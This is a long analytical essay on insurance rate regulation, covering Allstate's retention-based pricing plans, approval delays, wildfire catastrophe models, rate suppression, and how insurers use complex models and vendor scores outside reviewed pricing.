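In 2013, Allstate asked Maryland to approve a plan to move about 93,000 car insurance customers gradually from their old premiums toward the estimates of a new risk model. An additional factor determined how far each customer's premium would move. Allstate based it partly on a "retention model", which used dozens of characteristics to predict whether a customer would stay after a price change. The factors ranged from 0.1066 to 9.3823 and filled a table of 1,101 pages. Each line was readable, but nobody could have found a pattern by reading down the list.

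When Maryland's regulators asked for more information, Allstate supplied the current premium, the new model's estimate and the proposed premium for each customer. In May 2014 the state rejected the plan because Allstate was not limiting increases equally for customers with similar risks. The table shows three of the proposed changes to six-month premiums, which The Markup (2020), a news site that investigates technology, found in the filing.

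| Customer | Current premium | New risk estimate | Proposed premium | Proposed premium as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 42, Baltimore County | $3,611 | $4,776 | $4,317 | 90% |
| Woman, 42, Baltimore County | $1,885 | $3,052 | $1,971 | 65% |
| Woman, 45, Millersville | $1,500 | $693 | $1,497 | 216% |

The first two women's premiums needed to rise by almost the same dollar amount, but Allstate proposed to raise one by 20% and the other by 5%. The third woman should have paid less than half her current premium, but the proposal would have saved her only $3. No customer would have received a discount of more than 0.5%, although more than half of customers were due one. The missing discounts would have totaled over $10.5 million in the first six months.

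The Markup analyzed the data with Consumer Reports (2020), a consumer organization. They called the result a "suckers list" of big spenders because the 20% increases went to customers already paying about $1,900 or more. The label is a little unfair to Allstate where the increases are concerned, since the first woman in the table would still have paid less than her estimated risk justified. The stronger complaint is that customers who were due a discount would have kept paying too much.

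Allstate said the plan was meant to minimize disruption and called the reporting misleading because the plan never took effect. Limiting sudden increases is a legitimate aim, and the white paper accepts temporary caps that apply to whole groups. But the Maryland caps differed between customers for reasons unrelated to their expected claims.

The reporters found the pattern without seeing inside the retention model. They fitted a small decision tree, with at most three questions in a row, to 80% of the policies and tested it on the rest (The Markup, 2020). It correctly predicted whether a customer would get a decrease, a small increase or a large increase 99.69% of the time. That figure overstates the tree's success because one input, the difference between the current premium and the new estimate, nearly determines whether the premium goes up or down. A better measure is that the tree identified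 356 of the 366 large increases in the test data. In effect, the reporters had built a legible surrogate model from the outcomes alone, though it predicted only three broad categories, not exact premiums.

Reviewers needed to know what a model predicted, as well as its outcomes, to make some objections. Florida objected to the same kind of plan because it based premiums on a customer's "modeled reaction to rate changes". Checking the characteristics one at a time would not have been enough. Allstate told regulators in Georgia that they should approve its algorithm because states had already approved the variables in it. Rich Piazza, Louisiana's chief actuary, said the variables were less of a problem than the decision to charge people more if they were unlikely to leave. The NAIC's current checklists include questions about what a model optimizes and whether it accounts for anything besides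 differences in expected losses. An honest insurer can answer these questions as easily for a GBM as for a GLM.

### A plan that California approved

The California Department of Insurance reviewed and approved an Allstate pricing plan in 2011 that one of the department's senior actuaries later criticized. The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion* (2022) describes testimony from a case that began with a lawsuit in 2015. The department's actuary, Edward Cimini Jr., said Allstate had given smaller discounts to drivers with more than 39 years of experience, who were unlikely to shop around. An actuary hired by a consumer group estimated that Allstate had overcharged California drivers by about $1 billion in total. Allstate denied using price optimization in the state and pointed out that the department had approved the plan.

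Allstate later agreed to pay $25 million, and a federal court approved the settlement in May 2024, according to *Federal Court Approves $25 Million Class Action Settlement Regarding Allstate Auto Insurance* (2024) by Tycko & Zavareei, a law firm on the customers' side. Allstate did not admit wrongdoing, as Top Class Actions noted, so the settlement doesn't establish that the overcharge happened.

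The settlement covered customers for whom Allstate had selected a factor higher than both the current factor and the one its analysis indicated, according to Claim Depot's *Allstate California $25,000,000 Auto Rating Settlement*. If the current factor for long-experienced drivers is 0.80 and the indicated factor is 0.78, drivers given a selected factor of 0.84 would be covered. A reviewer with all three factors could run this check in a spreadsheet, whatever kind of model produced the indicated factor. A match would only be a reason to ask questions, because the white paper allows a selected factor outside the range between the current and indicated factors if the insurer discloses and justifies it.

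Applying the white paper's principle of equal premiums for equal risk profiles wouldn't have revealed this either. The paper defines a risk profile by the characteristics in the insurer's own rating plan, so all drivers with 40 years of experience and otherwise identical details have the same profile. They would all have paid the same price, even if it was too high for the whole group. The filing alone didn't show why Allstate chose its factors, so Cimini also relied on internal documents and employee depositions, which an ordinary rate review doesn't include.

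### What reviewers can miss

A filing describes how an insurer will treat each characteristic, but it doesn't show whether the insurer's information about a particular customer is correct. *Allstate, Homeowners' $4M Deal OK'd In Overcharge Dispute* (Patti, 2025) reported a settlement of claims that Allstate had overstated the size of customers' homes. Tomasz Serbinowski, an actuary at Utah's insurance department, gave the example of an owner who replaces a roof while the vendor's records still show the old one. He suggested that insurers tell each customer everything they obtained about that customer from other sources. Customers could then find errors that a reviewer couldn't detect by reading even the simplest GLM.

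Reviewers may also miss a price that falls more heavily on a protected group. The NAIC's staff don't test for this, and reviewers can't see it from a list of factors unless somebody links the customers to demographic data. The Markup did so for Maryland by matching zip codes to census figures, and found that the largest increases fell disproportionately on customers in areas that were more than 75% nonwhite. The method can't establish the race of individual customers, but it required only the proposed prices and where people lived. Insurers dispute whether states may apply such a test. NAMIC argued in 2020 that the legal test is whether a characteristic predicts losses, not whether it has an unequal effect or causes the losses.

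Some departments have too few people to examine filings closely. New Mexico told The Markup that it had approved an Allstate filing without review, as it normally did. Piazza said insurers don't lie but "just don't tell you unless you ask the right set of questions", and that his office didn't even know half the models' names. Requiring GLMs wouldn't solve this, because a GLM with dozens of interactions can take a specialist a long time to read. Dorothy Andrews, a statistician who reviewed filings for regulators, told an actuarial conference that too many variables with an unclear connection to risk could delay approval, according to a report posted by United Policyholders, a consumer group. The scores that insurers buy from vendors are even harder to examine. A framework that the NAIC (2026) drafted in July would give regulators direct access to vendors' data and models.

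Kevin Hennosy, a former public affairs manager at the NAIC, thinks these reviews are largely a pretense. In *Actuaries at Play*, Hennosy (2022) described the NAIC's 2020 guidance as advice for a reviewer who wants to appear to understand a model before rubber-stamping it, and argued that states lack the resources to regulate these models properly. New Mexico fits his description, and California's approval in 2011 lends it some support. But Maryland demanded data on every customer and then rejected the plan, and Pennsylvania brought up the location charge three times until the insurer removed it. Hennosy gave no figures on how often reviewers approve models unchanged, so his article can't show that rubber-stamping is typical.

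### Counting changed and rejected models

There seems to be no public count of the models that reviewers have changed or rejected. The closest is The Markup's tally for Allstate's retention models. At least three states rejected them, Allstate withdrew them in others after questions, and Utah and Colorado said they had made the company remove them. Filings in at least ten states still mentioned them in 2020. States treated the models very differently partly because their laws differ. Arkansas, for instance, said its law did not prohibit such a model.

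Totals for blocked price increases don't show what reviewers found by reading the models. CollisionWeek's *Pennsylvania Regulators Block 91 Million Auto Insurance Rate Increases* (2026) reports a large effect on prices, but a regulator can cut an average increase by disputing the insurer's forecast of claims, without examining the pricing model.

Much of the evidence needed for a count is confidential. Regulators discuss particular companies in closed sessions. The NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) lists two such sessions, in February and March 2026, without details. Insurers can also often keep parts of a filing secret. The Markup and Consumer Reports went through hundreds of Allstate filings, and only the Maryland one had the customer-level data they needed.

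The public records can also be misleading. Maryland's database lists the Allstate filing as "withdrawn", and the state at first told reporters that its rejection letter did not exist. In 2015, Allstate told Louisiana's regulators that no state had disapproved the plan. A researcher relying on these labels would miss Maryland's rejection, and would probably count Pennsylvania's filing with the 1,000% charge as an ordinary approval.

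## What do delay and price control add to the cost?

Slow approval and low approved prices can cost an insurer money even if its pricing model is as accurate as any other. People arguing about rate review often combine these costs with the cost of using a simpler model. To separate them, suppose an insurer collects $100 million a year and needs a 9% increase to cover its expected claims, its expenses and a reasonable profit.

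With a less accurate model, the insurer still collects $109 million, but some customers pay too much and others too little. It loses money only if the overcharged customers leave. If the regulator takes 38 days longer to approve the increase, the insurer loses about $940,000 once ($9 million × 38/365). If the regulator approves only 4.5%, the insurer is $4.5 million short every year until it wins another increase. This is rate suppression if the insurer was right about needing 9%, but if it exaggerated its costs, the regulator has stopped an excessive rate.

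### How long approval takes

ZestyAI measured approval times for the 20,183 filings it counted in the year to May 2026. According to Insurance Edge (2026), 8,776 of them, or 44%, received at least one objection, and an objection added a median of 38 days to approval. Regulators sent more than 35,000 objection letters, about four per filing that received an objection.

| Type of insurance | Filings | Share with an objection | Median days without one | Median days with one | Slowest state (median) |
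|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 4,297 | 53.2% | 13 | 56 | New York, 220 days |
| Personal car | 6,339 | 50.7% | 9 | 52 | California, 246 days |
| Commercial property | 9,547 | 34.3% | 7 | 33 | California, 252 days |

ZestyAI sells insurers risk models and a tool for analyzing filings, so it benefits if delays look expensive and avoidable. Its sample leaves out filings that insurers withdrew or regulators rejected, which may have involved the longest disputes. The filings that drew objections were probably larger or more complicated than the rest, so they might have taken longer even without the objections.

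The mix of states could also inflate the 38 days. For example, two states might each receive 100 filings. One takes 5 days over every filing and objects to 20, while the other takes 60 days over each and objects to 80. Across both states, the median would be 5 days for filings without an objection and 60 for filings with one, even though objections added no time in either state. ZestyAI found that the state generally matters more than the type of insurance, so a comparison within each state would be more informative.

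Some of the delay concerns models. In more than 20 states, the most common theme of car insurance objections was support for the GLM and its rating factors, such as how the insurer chose and validated its variables. These insurers had to answer questions even though they had filed the readable kind of model. For home insurance, Florida, South Carolina and Hawaii focused on the documentation of hurricane and wildfire models. But ZestyAI also describes the most common reasons for objections overall as procedural, such as missing forms, exhibits and attestations. It doesn't divide the 38 days between paperwork and models.

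### The value of a day

ZestyAI puts the cost of delay in home insurance at about $12 million a day. Insurance Edge's *ZestyAI Reckon Regulatory Delays Are Costing Insurers* (2026) gives the inputs, which are an average approved increase of 8.49% and $51.7 billion in annual premiums in states where insurers wait for formal approval:

$51.7 billion × 0.0849 / 365 ≈ $12 million

This assumes that every home insurer in those states has an increase of that size pending. It also counts only the effect on insurers. Policyholders keep the $12 million that insurers don't collect, so most of it is a transfer rather than a loss to the economy.

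Bryan Rehor of ZestyAI argues that delaying a rate increase doesn't benefit policyholders in the end. He says in *Regulator Objections Quantified* (Hemenway, 2026) that a 9% increase that stalls for a year becomes a 15% increase. The difference presumably comes from another year of rising claims, since 1.09 × 1.055 is about 1.15. Customers would have had to pay for that rise anyway, in a second increase. On Rehor's numbers, delay gives them a year at the old price and then one large increase instead of two smaller ones. A sudden 15% increase is harder on a household budget, but the final price is the same.

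He also argues that delays spread between states, because insurers schedule price changes in several states on a fixed calendar. A long dispute in one state can push back changes in three or four others where regulators raised no questions. This sounds plausible, though he gave no data. Delay can also cause harm beyond a transfer of money if an insurer stops accepting new customers while it waits for a price that covers their expected claims.

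### Proposition 103 and the 20-year average

California shows all three costs at once. Its voters passed Proposition 103 in 1988, which requires prior approval for most property and casualty rates. Consumer groups can take part in a case as "intervenors" and claim their costs and lawyers' fees, which insurers may ultimately pass on to policyholders, according to InsureReinsure's *California Intervenor Reforms Move to Final Review* (2026). In 2024, the department took an average of 256 days over filings without an intervenor, and some with one took nearly a year and a half, as Recamara (2026), in *44% of US rate filings draw a regulator objection, report finds*, noted. (Intervenors probably choose the largest and most disputed increases, so they didn't necessarily cause the whole difference.)

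An insurer that asks to raise its rates by more than 6.9% can face a costly public hearing. Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues (2024), in *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?*, plotted 636 requests for home insurance increases from 2008 to 2023 and found them bunched at exactly 6.9%. Many insurers evidently preferred a smaller increase to a hearing, although some have recently asked for 20% or more.

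The state also restricted how insurers could use wildfire catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible fire seasons. Insurers could use them to decide how much more to charge for a house in a canyon than for one in a city. But they had to justify the total they collected for catastrophes with an average of their own past catastrophe claims over at least 20 years.

Suppose an insurer had 18 quiet years that cost $2 million each and two fire years that cost $100 million each. The average is

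(18 × $2 million + 2 × $100 million) / 20 = $11.8 million

If hotter weather and new houses near forests have raised the expected cost to $18 million a year, the insurer will be $6.2 million short in an average year. After an unusually bad run of fires, the average of past losses might be too high instead.

Anybody can check a 20-year average, so this method was extremely legible. It was also inaccurate, and it could get the total wrong, not just the differences between customers, which the comparisons of car insurance models don't capture. When risk is rising, this kind of error suppresses rates, even if no official intends to hold prices down. The average also gave no credit for precautions such as clearing brush around a house, since past claims can't reflect work that owners have only just done.

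### California's new rules

In December 2024, after several insurers had pulled back from the state, Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara finalized rules that let insurers use catastrophe models for the total as well. In return, insurers must commit to writing more policies in wildfire-prone areas. The models must account for precautions that homeowners and communities take, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Lara announces enforcement of regulation to expand insurance coverage across state*.

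A modelling company first goes through a "pre-application required information determination". The California Department of Insurance's model adviser publishes a checklist, examines the model, and decides what information about it an insurer must make public in a rate filing. The adviser began with a model from the data company Verisk on February 20, 2025. The department says the determination is valid for four years unless the company substantively changes the model. By August 1, the department had finished reviewing three models, from Verisk, Moody's and Karen Clark & Company, according to *Department of Insurance expanding coverage for Californians who need it most* (2025). California accepted some of these models later than other states did. Karen Clark & Company's *KCC US Wildfire Model Completes California Department of Insurance Review Process* (2025) says that 24 other states had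 already accepted its model for rate filings.

The reviews took months, but many insurers can now rely on each one, as they do with Florida's hurricane models. The California Department of Insurance's *2025 Annual Report of the Commissioner* says that all but one of the approved filings under the new strategy took less than 120 days. If so, the department reviewed more complicated models in less than half the average time for 2024. However, the department counts from the day it gives public notice of a filing, so the figure excludes the time an insurer spends completing its application before then.

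On October 19, 2026, Lara added a voluntary review before the formal filing. According to Insurance Journal's *California Adds Voluntary Review Before Insurers File Rate Applications* (2026), the department can publish the range of rates it considers justified and any problems with the insurer's evidence. The insurer then accepts a lower rate or sends more evidence for its own. This may reduce later objections, but part of the work will happen earlier instead, so a fair measure of delay would have to count from the start of the voluntary review. The new system may change, because Jane Kim, who claimed victory in November's election for commissioner, will review Lara's reforms (Jergler, 2026, *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms*).

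### Wildfire prices for 100,000 homes

Boomhower and colleagues used California's public filings to study how insurers priced wildfire risk under the old rules. For 100,000 houses in 400 zip codes with high wildfire risk, they obtained estimates of expected annual wildfire loss from a catastrophe model by CoreLogic, a property data company, and calculated the premium that each of six large insurers would charge. The insurers' average premiums were similar, at around $2,400 for the five that operated statewide, but the highest and lowest premiums for the same house differed by almost $1,500 on average.

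For each insurer, the researchers estimated how much the premium rises with each extra dollar of expected wildfire loss. If premiums only covered costs, they would rise by at most about $1.18, including 18 cents for the capital an insurer needs in a very bad year. State Farm, which set separate prices for squares of land one kilometer across, was close to that benchmark. USAA, which used zip code factors derived from a catastrophe model, charged $2.17 for each extra dollar of expected loss, and Liberty Mutual, which used coarser zip code factors, charged $2.46.

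Boomhower and colleagues attribute the steeper prices mainly to the "winner's curse", a form of adverse selection. State Farm can charge less for safer houses, so a rival with a coarser model tends to end up insuring the more dangerous ones. In a simulation where every homeowner chose the cheaper of Allstate and State Farm, the houses Allstate won had expected wildfire losses about 50% higher than those it lost. When the simulation included a $500 switching cost, the gap for insurers with coarse models fell to between 5% and 10%. An insurer with a coarse model can protect itself by charging more in risky areas or staying out of them. Allstate and Nationwide generally refused new customers whose houses scored above 30 on a wildfire scale that runs from 5 to 100.

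State Farm's prices match the benchmark partly because both used CoreLogic's model. When Boomhower and colleagues repeated the analysis with public data from the US Forest Service, State Farm still appeared to have better information than its rivals, but its prices were now below the expected losses.

The study found only limited signs that regulation suppressed wildfire prices. In most risk groups, premiums matched or exceeded expected wildfire losses. They flattened only for the riskiest houses, a pattern Boomhower and colleagues call consistent with binding price rules but not proof of them. Their results don't rule out suppression for other reasons, such as rising construction costs. The results also suggest that model quality matters much more for wildfire insurance than it seems to for car insurance. Zip codes and CoreLogic's simpler risk score together explained only 46% of the variation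 in expected losses between houses.

Rate review may have discouraged insurers from using better models. A license for a leading wildfire model costs millions of dollars a year, and each insurer must also justify its prices with evidence about its own customers. Boomhower and colleagues think a company with few customers in fire areas may decide this isn't worth the money. *Welfare Impacts of Climate Risk Classification* (Boomhower and Fowlie, 2025) uses a theoretical model to show that more precise prices reward people for making their houses safer, but also expose households to the risk of being classed as expensive to insure.

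### Who pays for rate suppression

Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva (2022), in *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance*, studied rate suppression across the country. Using home insurance filings from 2009 to 2019, they divided the rate change each insurer received by the change it calculated it needed. The median ratio was 0.5, so in half the filings the insurer received no more than half of the change it had calculated. They then sorted states into high, medium and low "friction" groups by average ratio. They grouped states by outcome rather than by law partly because practitioners told them that insurers usually seek approval first even where the law doesn't require it, since refunding customers after a disapproval is so expensive.

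The 0.5 compares the rate increases insurers receive with those they calculate, so it doesn't mean that regulators cut requests in half. A California insurer that calculates 12%, files for 6.9% to avoid a hearing and gets all of it has a ratio of 0.575, although the regulator didn't reduce its request. Insurers could also lower the ratio by inflating their calculations. Oh and colleagues tested for this and found that insurers earned lower underwriting profits in high-friction states, and that their calculated rates responded to losses about equally everywhere. Both results suggest that exaggeration doesn't explain the difference between states.

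They then followed the same insurers across states. After large losses in a state, an insurer was more likely to file for a rate change there if the state had low friction. Insurers also raised prices in low-friction states after losses in high-friction ones, but not the other way round. For example, homeowners in low-friction Virginia could pay more after a disaster in high-friction California.

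Oh and colleagues tested whether insurers raise prices in a state such as Virginia because the fires led them to revise their estimates of climate risk everywhere. They compared zip codes on either side of state borders, where the weather is almost the same but the regulator is different. After a distant disaster, prices for the same kind of policy rose more on the low-friction side, and only at insurers with substantial exposure to the disaster. This pattern fits a cross-subsidy better than a revised estimate of risk.

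Without these spillovers, rates in low- and medium-friction states would have grown by an estimated 10 percentage points less. Rates in high-friction states would have grown by an estimated 13 points more if those states had regulated like the others. These effects are large, but they can't be attributed to price control alone. High-friction states may also restrict models, for example by banning catastrophe models or credit scores, and the ratio reflects the combined result.

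The 2022 draft of *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* described insurers' exits from strictly regulated states as relatively rare. The version published in *The Journal of Finance* concludes that the gap between prices and risks makes such exits more common. Homeowners in those states may therefore pay less for insurance but have fewer companies to buy it from.

### Savings for policyholders

Consumer groups count the increases that review prevents as savings. Balber (2026), in *Insurance Commissioner Silences Public Input on Rising Insurance Rates*, wrote for the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog that California's new voluntary route would have blocked $2.6 billion in past savings on car, home and liability insurance. The group intervenes in rate cases, so it has a stake in how the state runs and pays for them. It worries that the department and the insurer could settle on a rate before the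 public has a say. The department answers that intervenors can still take part in the formal case.

Insurers dispute that a smaller increase is a saving. In the Insurance Research Council's *Regulatory Delays and Disparities Challenge the Homeowners Insurance Market* (2025), Pat Schmid, president of this industry research group, says slow approval prevents rates from keeping up with claims, which leads to losses for insurers and strain on policyholders.

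Both sides could be right about different filings. Suppose an insurer with $100 million in premiums asks for a 12% increase and gets 6.9%. Its customers pay $5.1 million less in the first year. If its costs rose by 6%, the regulator prevented an overcharge. If they rose by 12%, the insurer has to cover the $5.1 million itself, and it may recover the money from customers in other states or stop selling policies. Only later claims can show which happened, and for wildfire that could take decades. The lower profits in high-friction states suggest that some of the savings there came from suppression, but low profits can also mean that regulators prevented overcharging.

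A second estimate from Consumer Watchdog is less persuasive. Balber (2026), in *Lara Black Box Model Rules Generate $571 Million in Rate Hikes*, reported that ten home insurers had asked for $571 million in increases under the new model rules and had added about 12,000 policies, or about $47,000 in increases per new policy. The small number of policies is a fair criticism of the bargain Lara made. But the insurers would charge the increases to all their customers, to pay for claims from all of them, and would have asked for some increase under the old rules too. The $47,000 doesn't measure the cost of the new rules, which is the difference between the increases under the new rules and the old ones.

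### Costs that legible models would leave in place

If every insurer filed a model that a reviewer could read in an hour, approval would probably be somewhat faster. Regulators would still raise many of their objections, because they already raise them about GLMs. Those objections are more about the evidence for a variable than the meaning of its factor. Missing forms, short-staffed departments, public hearings and intervenors would cause as much delay as before. California's 6.9% threshold depends on the size of a rate increase, so it applies equally to a GLM and a neural network.

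Readable models might not reduce rate suppression at all. They might even make it easier, because an official who wants a lower price could see which assumption to dispute. They might also make it more embarrassing, because everyone could see that the approved price was below a well-supported estimate. Nobody seems to have studied which effect is stronger.

Insurers lose accuracy by using a readable model unless the best readable model is as good as the best opaque one. The two are nearly equal for car insurance, but this is much less likely for wildfire, where the readable alternative was a 20-year average. An estimate of what legibility costs insurers should therefore include the errors caused by that average, but not ZestyAI's $12 million a day, most of which would be the same for any model.

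## Where did insurers use complex models instead?

Insurers use complex models to choose customers, target advertising and handle claims, and they buy scores produced by other companies' complex models. Rate review may have caused some displacement, which is the movement of complex models from a reviewed activity, in this case pricing, to one that regulators review less or not at all. There is evidence that insurers use complex models for these other purposes, but not that they would have used the same models to set prices without rate review.

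An insurer that expects objections to a complex pricing model has four options. It can use the model lawfully in a part of the business with lighter review, buy a finished score from an outside company and file only a table of factors for the score, or move to a market where regulators don't review prices. It can also conceal the model, or what the model does, from a regulator who is entitled to know. Only concealment is strictly evasion, because an insurer that takes any of the other three options follows the existing rules.

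### Choosing customers, advertising and claims

Suppose the insurer in the earlier example charges every driver $500, although half cost it $400 and half cost $600, and its GBM can distinguish the two groups but its filed GLM can't. The insurer can still use the GBM in underwriting, to reject drivers predicted to cost more than $500, or in marketing, to advertise only to those predicted to cost less. The filed prices don't change and a reviewer finds nothing wrong with them, but the insurer earns $100 on each low-cost driver it attracts. High-cost drivers might have paid a surcharge if the GBM had set the prices, but instead they are rejected or never see the advertisement.

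In California, Allstate and Nationwide generally refused new customers whose houses had high wildfire scores. This is probably the closest documented case to insurers moving complex models from pricing into underwriting, since the state restricted how they could use wildfire models in their prices. But State Farm put detailed risk information into its prices under the same rules, so the rules can't fully explain the refusals.

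The evidence from marketing is weaker. Cole and colleagues report that targeted online advertising was the most common use of AI in marketing in the NAIC's surveys. Insurers also used AI to pick people to contact by mail or phone, and to offer discounts to existing customers. But in a 2024 report they cite, marketing and sales was the top use of AI among companies of all kinds. Most of those companies have no rate filings to avoid, so insurers would probably have used AI for advertising anyway.

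Insurers' accounts of whether they use AI in underwriting are inconsistent. In the NAIC's 2023 survey, nearly half of home insurers reported using it for that purpose. But Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told state regulators in August 2026 that companies typically say they don't use AI in underwriting, or that they monitor it if they do. According to the minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), he added that its usual purpose is to turn unstructured information into structured data. A program that copies details from a document into an application form doesn't predict risk, so insurers couldn't have used it as a price factor and didn't move it from pricing to underwriting.

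A claims model can change what customers get for the same premium. In a class action against State Farm that Cole and colleagues describe, the plaintiffs allege that algorithmic tools for detecting fraud and processing claims led to racial disparities. One plaintiff compared the handling of her claim with that of a White neighbor's claim for similar roof damage. A rate reviewer couldn't find such a disparity in a filing, because neighbors who pay the same approved premium can still be treated very differently after a storm. Even so, rate review probably didn't push most claims models out of pricing, because they use details of a claim, such as photographs of the damage, that don't exist when the insurer sets the price.

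### One customer in two tiers

Tier placement is a better candidate for displacement, because the model's prediction still affects the price. The customer in the earlier GLM tariff pays $831.60 after factors for age, mileage and type of car. The insurer could add a factor for one of 20 tiers, which a GBM assigns as described earlier.

| | Placed in tier 4 | Placed in tier 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Base premium | $600 | $600 |
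| Under 25 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Low mileage | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Type of car | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Tier | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| Premium | $706.86 | $1,039.50 |

The customer's age, mileage and car are the same in both columns, but the premium is 47% higher in tier 14.

The insurer could get the same result without a tier factor if it owned two companies. Suppose one has a base premium of $510 and the other $750, and both use the same three factors. The customer again pays either $706.86 or $1,039.50, depending on which company insures them. Each company's filing is complete by itself, and the choice between the two prices looks like underwriting because one company rejects the customer and the other accepts them.

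Whether this avoids review depends on whether the state requires the insurer to file the placement rule. Rating laws commonly require "supplementary rating information", which includes the rules needed to work out a premium. A rule for placing customers in tiers within one company fits that description well, but a rule for choosing between two companies fits it less clearly. Some states have more specific rules:

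| State | Rule |
|---|---|
| New York | Insurers file their tier programs for car insurance, including the placement rules |
| Florida | Insurers file underwriting rules for personal car and home insurance, even if the rules aren't in the rating manual |
| Washington | Insurers can't use credit history for personal insurance prices or eligibility unless the scoring model is on file |
| California | A group of companies must offer a good driver the policy from whichever of its companies has the lowest rate |

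This list is incomplete. The NAIC's lists of filing laws show when an insurer may use a new rate, but not whether a placement rule counts as part of the rate.

California's rule is unusual because it limits where insurers can place drivers instead of requiring an explanation. If both companies would accept a good driver, the group has to offer the $706.86 policy, whatever its GBM predicts. New York restricted the inputs in 2017 by limiting the use of education and occupation in tier placement, after insurers had used them to sort drivers. This shows that tiers can be based on characteristics regulators object to, but not that insurers used tiers to get a complex model past a reviewer.

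Insurers had other reasons to sort customers into tiers. They ran separate companies for "preferred" and "nonstandard" drivers long before gradient boosting machines (GBMs) were practical. If the filing includes the GBM that assigns the tiers, the insurer has changed how it presents the model but hasn't moved it out of review.

### Scores from aerial images and driving data

Insurers can also buy scores from vendors that use complex models. For home insurance, a vendor photographs roofs from aircraft or satellites, and a neural network checks the images for damage, stains or overhanging trees and gives each address a score. For car insurance, a phone app, a plug-in device or the car itself records data such as speed, hard braking and the time of day, and the vendor's model turns a few months of driving into a score. The insurer might then file a table that assigns a factor to each score,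 such as 0.95 for a roof score of 8 and 1.15 for a score of 5. The table is legible, but the model that produced the scores belongs to the vendor.

An insurer that uses a score to set a rating factor has to file the factor. If it uses the same score to refuse a new customer or drop an existing one, there may be no rate filing, although other laws restrict when an insurer can cancel or refuse to renew a policy.

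Nobody appears to have shown that insurers buy scores to avoid review, and insurers have other good reasons to buy them. A vendor can photograph the whole country once and sell the results to many insurers, while a small insurer could not justify the cost of its own aircraft. Buying a score also doesn't reliably avoid review, since NAIC staff review the models of vendors that operate in at least ten states.

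Vendors often claim that their models are trade secrets. Sometimes this keeps a model from the public but not from the regulator. In Washington, for example, state reviewers can examine filed credit scoring models that are kept confidential from customers and competitors. The problem is more serious when even the insurer doesn't have the model. Mondaq reported that regulators complain they can't get information about outside data and models from an insurer that lacks it. Such an insurer can truthfully answer that it doesn't know how the score works. A regulator reviewing a rate filing could refuse the factor for lack of support, but can't do so if the insurer uses the score only for marketing, because the score isn't a rating factor.

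Imsirovic also pointed out that a vendor's update can change how a system behaves even if the insurer changes nothing. Suppose an update lowers the score of an unchanged roof from 8 to 5. If the premium before the roof factor is $2,000, the factors above raise the final premium from $1,900 to $2,300, even though the filed table is still the one the state approved. A reviewer would notice only if the state required the insurer to report new versions of the vendor's model, or if enough customers complained.

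### Surplus lines

Surplus-lines insurance is a legal market for risks that ordinary licensed insurers won't cover, such as an unusual factory or a house in a canyon that burns often. A broker often has to show first that licensed insurers declined the customer. States largely exempt these policies from rate filing, so insurers can price them with any model. But customers usually aren't protected by the state fund that pays claims when a licensed insurer fails.

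Insurers mostly can't use this route for personal car insurance, because states generally require drivers to buy compulsory cover from a licensed insurer. It is much more relevant to homes exposed to fires and hurricanes. Under the 20-year average, the California insurer discussed earlier could charge for only $11.8 million a year in catastrophe costs, although its expected cost had risen to $18 million. A surplus-lines company in the same group could use a catastrophe model and charge for all $18 million.

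Of the three lawful routes, exit is the one that regulation most plausibly caused insurers to take. Oh and colleagues concluded that exits are more common where approved prices fall short of risks. But the insurer in the example leaves because it is $6.2 million short. It would have no reason to leave if the state had approved $18 million based on a one-page calculation, but it would still have one if the state had accepted its catastrophe model and then cut the price. Exit is therefore mainly evidence about rate suppression.

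California's experience is hard to interpret because its rule about evidence also limited the total that insurers could collect. The December 2024 reform relaxed both restrictions at once, so even if many insurers return, it will be difficult to tell whether they did so because they could use the models or because they could collect more.

### Concealment

Concealment is the hardest response to study because successful concealment leaves no evidence. The closest known examples involve price optimization, which some insurers may have hidden from regulators. Allstate's incorrect statement to Louisiana's regulators is a weaker example, because the company had filed its plan there and misstated only the plan's history in other states.

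An insurer could hide price optimization behind a generalized linear model (GLM) just as well as behind a more complex model. None of the cases shows an insurer concealing a model because it was too complex to explain.

### The AI bulletin and state rules

Regulators have responded to insurers' growing use of AI outside rate filings by asking about it directly. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin, a template that each state can issue to its insurers. Wisconsin's version, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, 2025), reminds insurers that any decision affecting consumers must comply with existing insurance law, even if an AI system made or supported it. It also describes the documents the state may request in an investigation. The bulletin covers underwriting, marketing and claims as well as pricing.

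The bulletin gives regulators a basis for asking about these other uses, but it doesn't require prior approval for them. An insurer that moves a GBM from pricing to underwriting can start using it immediately and has to explain it only if a regulator asks.

New York is among the states that have gone further. In January 2024 it proposed that insurers test AI systems and outside consumer data for fairness before using them in underwriting or pricing. Insurers had no such obligation at the time, according to Bailey in *NY's proposed AI rules seen as just the start for insurance carriers*. The final guidance, issued that July, treats underwriting and pricing together, so an insurer gains little by moving a model from one to the other. The guidance doesn't cover marketing or claims in the same way.

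Colorado's broader law, passed in 2021, prohibits unfair discrimination through outside data and algorithms in marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims. The state began with detailed rules for life insurers and extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025. Neither state requires a particular kind of model. Insurers can use a GBM or a GLM as long as it passes the tests, so these rules give them less reason to simplify their models than a reviewer who wants to read every factor does.

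### Registering the vendors

The NAIC has also been working on the problem of models that insurers can't explain. Its first draft, *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), would give regulators access to vendors' data and models while protecting the vendors' intellectual property. The draft covered pricing, underwriting, claims, marketing, fraud detection and reviews of medical treatment.

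At a December 2025 meeting, Colorado's Jason Lapham described a plan in which a vendor would register with the state, explain how it governs its models, and agree to let regulators examine them. Insurers could use the vendor's products once the state approved its governance. According to NAIC (2025) minutes, the vendor wouldn't need a license in every state. Approval would cover only the vendor's procedures, so a registered vendor could still sell a score the state hadn't examined.

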